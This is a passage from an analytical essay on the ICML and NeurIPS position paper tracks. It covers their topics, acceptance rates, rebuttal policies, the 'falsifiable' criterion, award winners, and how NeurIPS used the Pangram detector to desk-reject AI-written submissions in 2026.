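Evaluation was the most common subject, taken up by a quarter of the papers. Many of these argued that current tests of AI are poor and looked to other fields for better ones. One oral recommended principles from the study of animal cognition, and a poster argued that evaluation should draw on how we test humans. Hanna Wallach and her co-authors described the evaluation of generative AI as a measurement problem for social science. D. Sculley and colleagues looked within AI instead, arguing in an oral that AI competitions already provide "the gold standard".

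In a spotlight paper, Sam Bowyer, Laurence Aitchison and Desi Ivanova advised researchers not to use the central limit theorem, a standard basis for calculating error bars, when testing a language model on fewer than a few hundred questions. Two posters criticized benchmarks for graphs (data about networks of connected things), and one warned that poor benchmarks would make the whole area irrelevant.

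Yang and colleagues sorted the papers by type of main claim instead of by subject, using a language model to classify each paper from its full text. Of the 96 ICML papers, including the 23 rejected ones, 79 percent proposed adjusting an existing practice and 11.5 percent proposed a new direction for the field. A person who labeled the papers from both conferences without seeing the model's labels agreed with them 81 percent of the time. Some disagreement is unavoidable because a paper that criticizes a benchmark often also proposes a replacement.

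The track published more than one side of an argument. Seungwook Han and colleagues had a spotlight paper on what general intelligence requires, while Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 co-authors argued in a poster that researchers should stop treating artificial general intelligence as the field's guiding goal. One of those co-authors, Katherine Heller, had helped set up the track as a program chair in 2024. Nuria Oliver, another 2024 program chair, co-wrote a spotlight paper criticizing how machine learning categorizes race.

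### AI safety and governance

The two rows on safety and on law, policy and society contain 22 papers, or 30 percent of the total. They contain half of the orals but only one of the twelve spotlights. With so few papers in each group, this difference could easily be chance. It also depends on the sorting rule, because one of the spotlights in the evaluation row could also count as governance. In that paper, Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors argued that AI companies shouldn't be the only ones to evaluate their own general-purpose systems, and called for outside evaluation and a way to disclose flaws.

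The talks on these subjects mostly addressed existing or near-term problems. Ruth Appel argued that people regulating generative AI can learn from the regulation of social media. She also co-wrote the oral on approximating political neutrality in AI and the spotlight by Longpre and colleagues. Tobin South and colleagues argued that AI agents, which act on a person's behalf, need authenticated delegation so that others can verify who authorized an agent. Moming Duan and colleagues warned that current model licensing practices were leading the field into legal trouble.

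The posters covered a wider range of dangers. Serena Booth presented strong consumer protection as a defense for AI safety in the United States. Paul Youssef and colleagues warned about the risks of model editing, which changes particular facts or behaviors in a trained language model. Sarah Meiklejohn and colleagues pointed to a problem in the model supply chain, a security concern for anyone who builds on someone else's model.

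"Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment", a poster, was the only accepted paper whose title mentioned a threat to humanity as a whole. In the only oral with "AI Safety" in its title, Sanchaita Hazra, Bodhisattwa Prasad Majumder and Tuhin Chakrabarty argued that the field should prioritize the future of work.

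## How selective and how strict a position track should be

NeurIPS opened its own position track in 2025. Its chairs, Barbara Engelhardt and Katherine Gorman, admired ICML's track but wanted the two to be "distinct and unique". They accepted far fewer papers than ICML and didn't let authors respond to reviews in the usual way.

Most of what organizers have published about running such a track comes from NeurIPS. ICML's 2025 chairs don't seem to have written a retrospective, and they had no obvious place to put one, because ICML only started an official blog for its 2026 conference (Kamath, Gorman and Emerson, 2026, *What the ICML 2026 Communications Chairs Were Up To*). They might have drawn different lessons from those of the NeurIPS organizers.

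### How many papers to accept

NeurIPS received 657 position papers by May 2025 and desk-rejected 140, or 21 percent. The chairs turned away papers if they had trouble understanding the argument, if the formatting was wrong, or if the title didn't match the argument. They also turned away "semi-technical papers", whose authors presented a method with benchmark results and argued that everyone should use it. People did all the screening by hand and checked every rejection a second time. The chairs still apologized for the terse explanations they sent authors, and returned a few papers to review after further debate.

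After withdrawals, NeurIPS accepted 40 of the remaining 496 papers, or 8 percent of the papers it fully considered and 6 percent of those it received. At the 27 percent rate of ICML's main track, it would have accepted about 134 of the 496.

The NeurIPS chairs deliberately accepted few position papers so that they could give each author more attention, including new forms of presentation and advice on communicating the message. They wanted the papers to start a wide public discussion, so they also passed over some excellent papers on specialized subjects that fewer people could have discussed.

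A conference can promote a few papers without rejecting the rest. ICML accepted 73 position papers that year and chose twelve of them for talks. The talks gave those twelve a large audience, whereas a poster among thousands is unlikely to start a public debate.

Authors complained that the NeurIPS track was exclusive and left out too many viewpoints. The chairs stood by their decision for 2025, replying that the 40 accepted papers touched on many of the topics people had raised. This only partly answers the complaint, because a track can cover a topic and still publish just one side of it. The chairs concluded that future tracks should have the resources to accept a larger share of submissions.

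NeurIPS (2026) promised more consistent standards and acceptance rates across its tracks for 2026. It also responded to a complaint that the 2025 track had been biased against technical topics. The organizers attributed the complaint partly to the semi-technical papers, which belonged elsewhere, but conceded that their reviewers might have been skewed towards certain kinds of expertise. They planned to recruit reviewers from a pool shared with the other tracks, and gave "Bayesian learning is crucial for LLMs" as an example of a position they would welcome.

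ICML's track was probably less selective than the first NeurIPS track, at least in 2026. The ICML track received 743 submissions that year, and its list of accepted papers appears to have well over 100 entries, which suggests an acceptance rate of at least about 13 percent. ICML has published an exact count of accepted papers only for the main track.

### Whether authors may answer their reviews

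In 2025 ICML seems to have given position paper authors the same chance to respond to reviews as other authors. NeurIPS replaced the author response with a survey in which authors could report problems with their reviews, and set up a process to adjudicate possible reviewer misconduct.

The organizers first explained this in *What's Next on the Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2025). They argued that authors mostly use rebuttals to clear up misunderstandings about experiments, and reviewers of position papers don't evaluate experiments. They wanted authors to debate the substance in public rather than privately with reviewers.

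This explanation isn't very convincing. A reviewer can misread an argument as easily as an experiment, for instance by taking a claim about some AI systems as a claim about all of them. An author can correct that in two sentences. A public correction might help other readers, but it helps the author only if the people deciding on the paper see it in time.

After the decisions, NeurIPS gave reasons that fit the survey better. The chairs said they had little time and cited research suggesting that rebuttals can be biased and expose reviewers to "peer review bullying". They also said they had read all the survey answers, including authors' plans for revising their papers, and had considered them in the final decisions. So authors could influence the outcome, but they couldn't discuss their papers with reviewers.

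The NeurIPS track ran late even though it had dropped the rebuttal. It had planned to announce decisions on 18 September 2025, but around 35 percent of its reviewers were unresponsive. If they had an average share of the 1,488 reviews needed (three for each of 496 papers), the chairs had to replace about 520. Because of the delay, some authors missed deadlines for resubmitting rejected papers elsewhere. When the chairs saw that decisions would be late, they emailed authors to suggest preparing their papers for other conferences in the meantime.

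The chairs concluded that they should have recruited more reviewers, assigned more of them to each paper, and given clearer guidance with examples. They attributed part of the trouble to the format, since reviewers weren't sure what to expect of a position paper.

In 2026, NeurIPS scheduled a week of discussion between authors and reviewers, from 27 July to 3 August. If reviewers of position papers missed their deadlines, the conference could also withhold the reviews of their own papers, even those in other tracks. ICML's 2025 track, which was exempt from reciprocal reviewing, could have benefited from something similar.

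### What makes an argument scholarly

Dale Schuurmans replaced Wagstaff for 2026 and ran ICML's track with Jerry Zhu. That year ICML added to its call for position papers that a position had to be "non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable" when set against credible opposing views to count as a scientific contribution. ICML discouraged both technical papers with "a minor persuasive element" and nontechnical papers that promote unsupported opinion.

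ICML also made small changes to the older criteria. In 2025 it required a paper's topic to be important and likely to inspire discussion, but in 2026 it applied that requirement to the position itself, so authors could no longer make up for a bland claim by choosing an important topic.

The requirement that a position be falsifiable is harder to interpret. The philosopher Karl Popper popularized falsifiability as a test of whether a claim is scientific. A claim passes if some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" passes because one black swan would refute it. But it's unclear what observation would refute "AI companies should disclose their training data".

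An argument for disclosure would normally combine a factual claim with a value judgment. The factual claim might be that disclosure helps outsiders find stolen or faulty data, which researchers could test by comparing companies that disclose with companies that don't. The value judgment might be that finding such data matters more than protecting trade secrets, which no such comparison could settle. If the factual claim proved false, this argument would fail, though someone could still favor disclosure for another reason.

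A value judgment can't be falsifiable in Popper's sense, but an argument for one can have falsifiable parts. The falsifiability rule makes sense if it means that authors should identify those parts and say what would change their minds. ICML defines position papers as papers about what people should do, and reviewers who took the rule literally would have to reject most of them.

ICML's list of accepted papers suggests that reviewers didn't take it literally. Some of the papers meet Popper's standard of falsifiability. Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani argued that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially, disputing a well-known analysis by the research organization METR. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found that the point where growth begins to slow had already passed. New measurements could disprove their claim. Nikita Marshalkin tested 14 models that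 estimate a person's age from a photograph, and argued that the models can't identify individuals and so don't process biometric data. Others could check his measurements, although what counts as biometric data is partly a legal question.

Other accepted papers would fail a literal test. Ted Fujimoto and a co-author argued that AI researchers must take a leading role in arms control. Vacslav Glukhov argued that whether two trained models count as the same model is a matter of convention. A critic could show that this view has absurd consequences, but it's hard to imagine an experiment that would refute it.

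NeurIPS worded its 2026 call better, asking for papers that "invite discussion and refutation", since people can refute a position by reasoning as well as by observation. NeurIPS allowed evidence from any discipline but required authors to ground claims about machine-learning systems in appropriate technical research, and warned that an urgent cause doesn't excuse a weak argument. It encouraged a section on opposing views but, unlike ICML, didn't require one.

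ICML's other new criterion in 2026 was a call to action. By the end of a paper, readers should know "what steps should be taken by whom". In her accepted paper, for example, Michelle Vaccaro argued that researchers should preregister experiments with AI agents. This means publishing their plans before collecting data, so that they can't quietly rerun an experiment until it gives the result they want. She supplied a template and called on conferences, journals and funders to make preregistration standard.

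The criterion discourages papers that complain without calling for anyone to act. It also disadvantages papers that identify a serious problem before anyone knows how to solve it. Kulveit and colleagues, who knew of no workable plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, would have had more trouble meeting it than Vaccaro.

The year's Outstanding Position Paper was "Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit", by Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann. They argued that methods for aligning AI systems with human values can also help authorities control what people read. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*, praised the paper's real-world evidence and its proposals for limiting misuse. An honorable mention went to Li Qiwei and three co-authors, who argued that research on deepfakes neglects the people harmed by AI-generated intimate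 images made without their consent.

Area chairs nominated papers for the award, and Schuurmans and Zhu each independently read all the nominees. Their rankings were nearly identical, with the same two papers on top. This is some evidence that experienced readers can agree on what makes a good position paper, though the two had also run the track together. The main track used an 11-member committee for its awards.

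The winning paper also shows how awkward the word "falsifiable" is. One good example is enough to show that a tool can be misused, but no number of harmless uses would show that it can't. Such a claim can be important and true even though it is almost impossible to falsify by Popper's test.

### How much AI writing to allow

In 2026, NeurIPS required authors to substantially write their position papers themselves. They could use AI in their research, but in the paper itself they could use it only for copy-editing or similar minor changes. They also had to declare how they had used it.

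In June, NeurIPS (2026) announced that it would desk-reject 178 position papers, 18.4 percent of all submissions, for breaking this rule. It asked for proof of compliance for another 123 papers, or 12.7 percent.

The track's chairs, Alex Lu, Seth Lazar and David Rugamer, argued that AI-written text is often slick but can depart from what the authors meant, which leaves reviewers to check it. If the text is good, it's unclear who deserves credit for it. The chairs saw little benefit from AI writing to offset these problems in papers whose whole purpose is to argue.

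They measured AI use with a detector from the company Pangram. It divides a paper into passages, estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text, and flags those above 75 percent. The paper's score is the percentage of its passages flagged. With the usual passages of 250 to 350 words, 28 percent of the papers scored 100, compared with 2 percent of a sample from the NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets. Position papers may attract more AI writing because they don't need experiments, so a language model can draft the whole paper.

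A long passage can be flagged because of a few sentences, so the chairs switched to passages of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring at least 90 then fell from 42.7 to 12.7 percent. They also had GPT-5.5 alter ten passages published before ChatGPT existed, with changes ranging from proofreading to complete rewriting. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden uses and none of the permitted ones. It never flagged a passage in which AI had written 20 percent or less.

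The chairs combined the scores with other information about the authors:

| Score | Further condition | Decision | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 or more | None | Desk rejection | 77 |
| 80 or more | An author had several solo papers, at least one scoring this high, or an author had another desk-rejected paper | Desk rejection | 79 |
| 50 or more | The authors denied using AI or made no declaration | Desk rejection | 22 |
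| 80 to 90 | None | Desk rejection unless the authors could prove compliance | 123 |

If 12.7 percent of papers scored at least 90, there should be about 123 of them, but the first row has only 77. The chairs may have counted the others in the second and third rows.

False flags on purely human writing were probably not the main problem. As a control, the chairs tested 159 papers from a 2022 conference on fairness and accountability, and none scored as high as 50. That result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2 percent, or some 19 of the 969 submissions, but audits had put Pangram's rate below 0.1 percent, or about one paper. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) describes another test of the detector, in which a blogger checked whether it mistakes careful African English for AI writing. The blogger ran it on 150 articles that the *Pan African Review*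 had published before 2024, and it flagged none.

Pangram's result can still depend on how someone divides the text. The essayist Freddie deBoer (2026), in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, reported that it labeled about 300 words of his as entirely AI-written, but labeled the 5,000-word essay containing them as entirely human. He could also split the flagged section into pieces that it didn't flag. One such passage wouldn't have been enough to get a NeurIPS paper rejected, since at least half of the text had to be flagged. But the chairs used shorter passages than the detector's default, and they had only small tests of how well it works on passages that short.

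The further conditions are easier to criticize than the detector. In the third row, the chairs treated a denial of AI use as a reason to reject, although their main evidence that it was false was the detector score itself. An author who honestly denied using AI could therefore do worse than one with the same score who admitted to some use. In the second row, another high score adds less evidence than it seems to, because a detector that wrongly flags one paper for its author's style will probably flag the author's other papers too.

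Authors who could appeal had until 15 June to supply an online version history. It had to include a draft from before they used AI, one from just after, and the final paper, along with an analysis showing that AI had added no new substance. NeurIPS hadn't told authors in its call to keep such a history, so someone who followed the rule but worked in an offline file might have had nothing to show. The chairs said they might consider equivalent evidence. They don't appear to have published how many of the 123 papers survived.

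ICML was much more permissive in 2026. It let authors use AI to help with both research and writing, including for position papers, provided that they took responsibility for everything in the paper. But Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues warned in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that a single low-quality AI-generated submission could lead to the desk rejection of every paper by any of its authors.

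ICML was stricter with reviewers. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that it desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of all submissions, because 506 reviewers supplied by authors broke its rules on using AI in reviews.

ICML's rule for authors doesn't require anyone to work out whether a person or an AI wrote a sentence, but reviewers still have to read whatever is submitted. Kevin Munger, a journal editor, described this problem from a reviewer's side in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad* (2026). In two months, three journals sent him papers that he judged to be largely or substantially AI-generated. All three required authors to disclose AI use, but the disclosures were missing or incomplete, and the editors wouldn't act when he complained. He recommends rejecting such papers for being bad, which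 avoids the need for a detector, but someone has to read them first.

Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair in 2026, is also an editor of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. In August he picked ten papers that he would otherwise have desk-rejected and invited their authors to talk with him. According to *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Machine Heart), authors turned up for seven of the papers. For three papers, they couldn't answer basic questions, such as what problem the paper addressed or what a symbol meant. Shah rejected all ten.

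An interview can show whether authors understand their own argument, though not who wrote the text. Understanding matters more in a position paper. Interviews take more work than running a detector. At twenty minutes each, interviews about the 123 papers that NeurIPS queried would have taken about 41 hours, which the three chairs and their two assistants could have shared.
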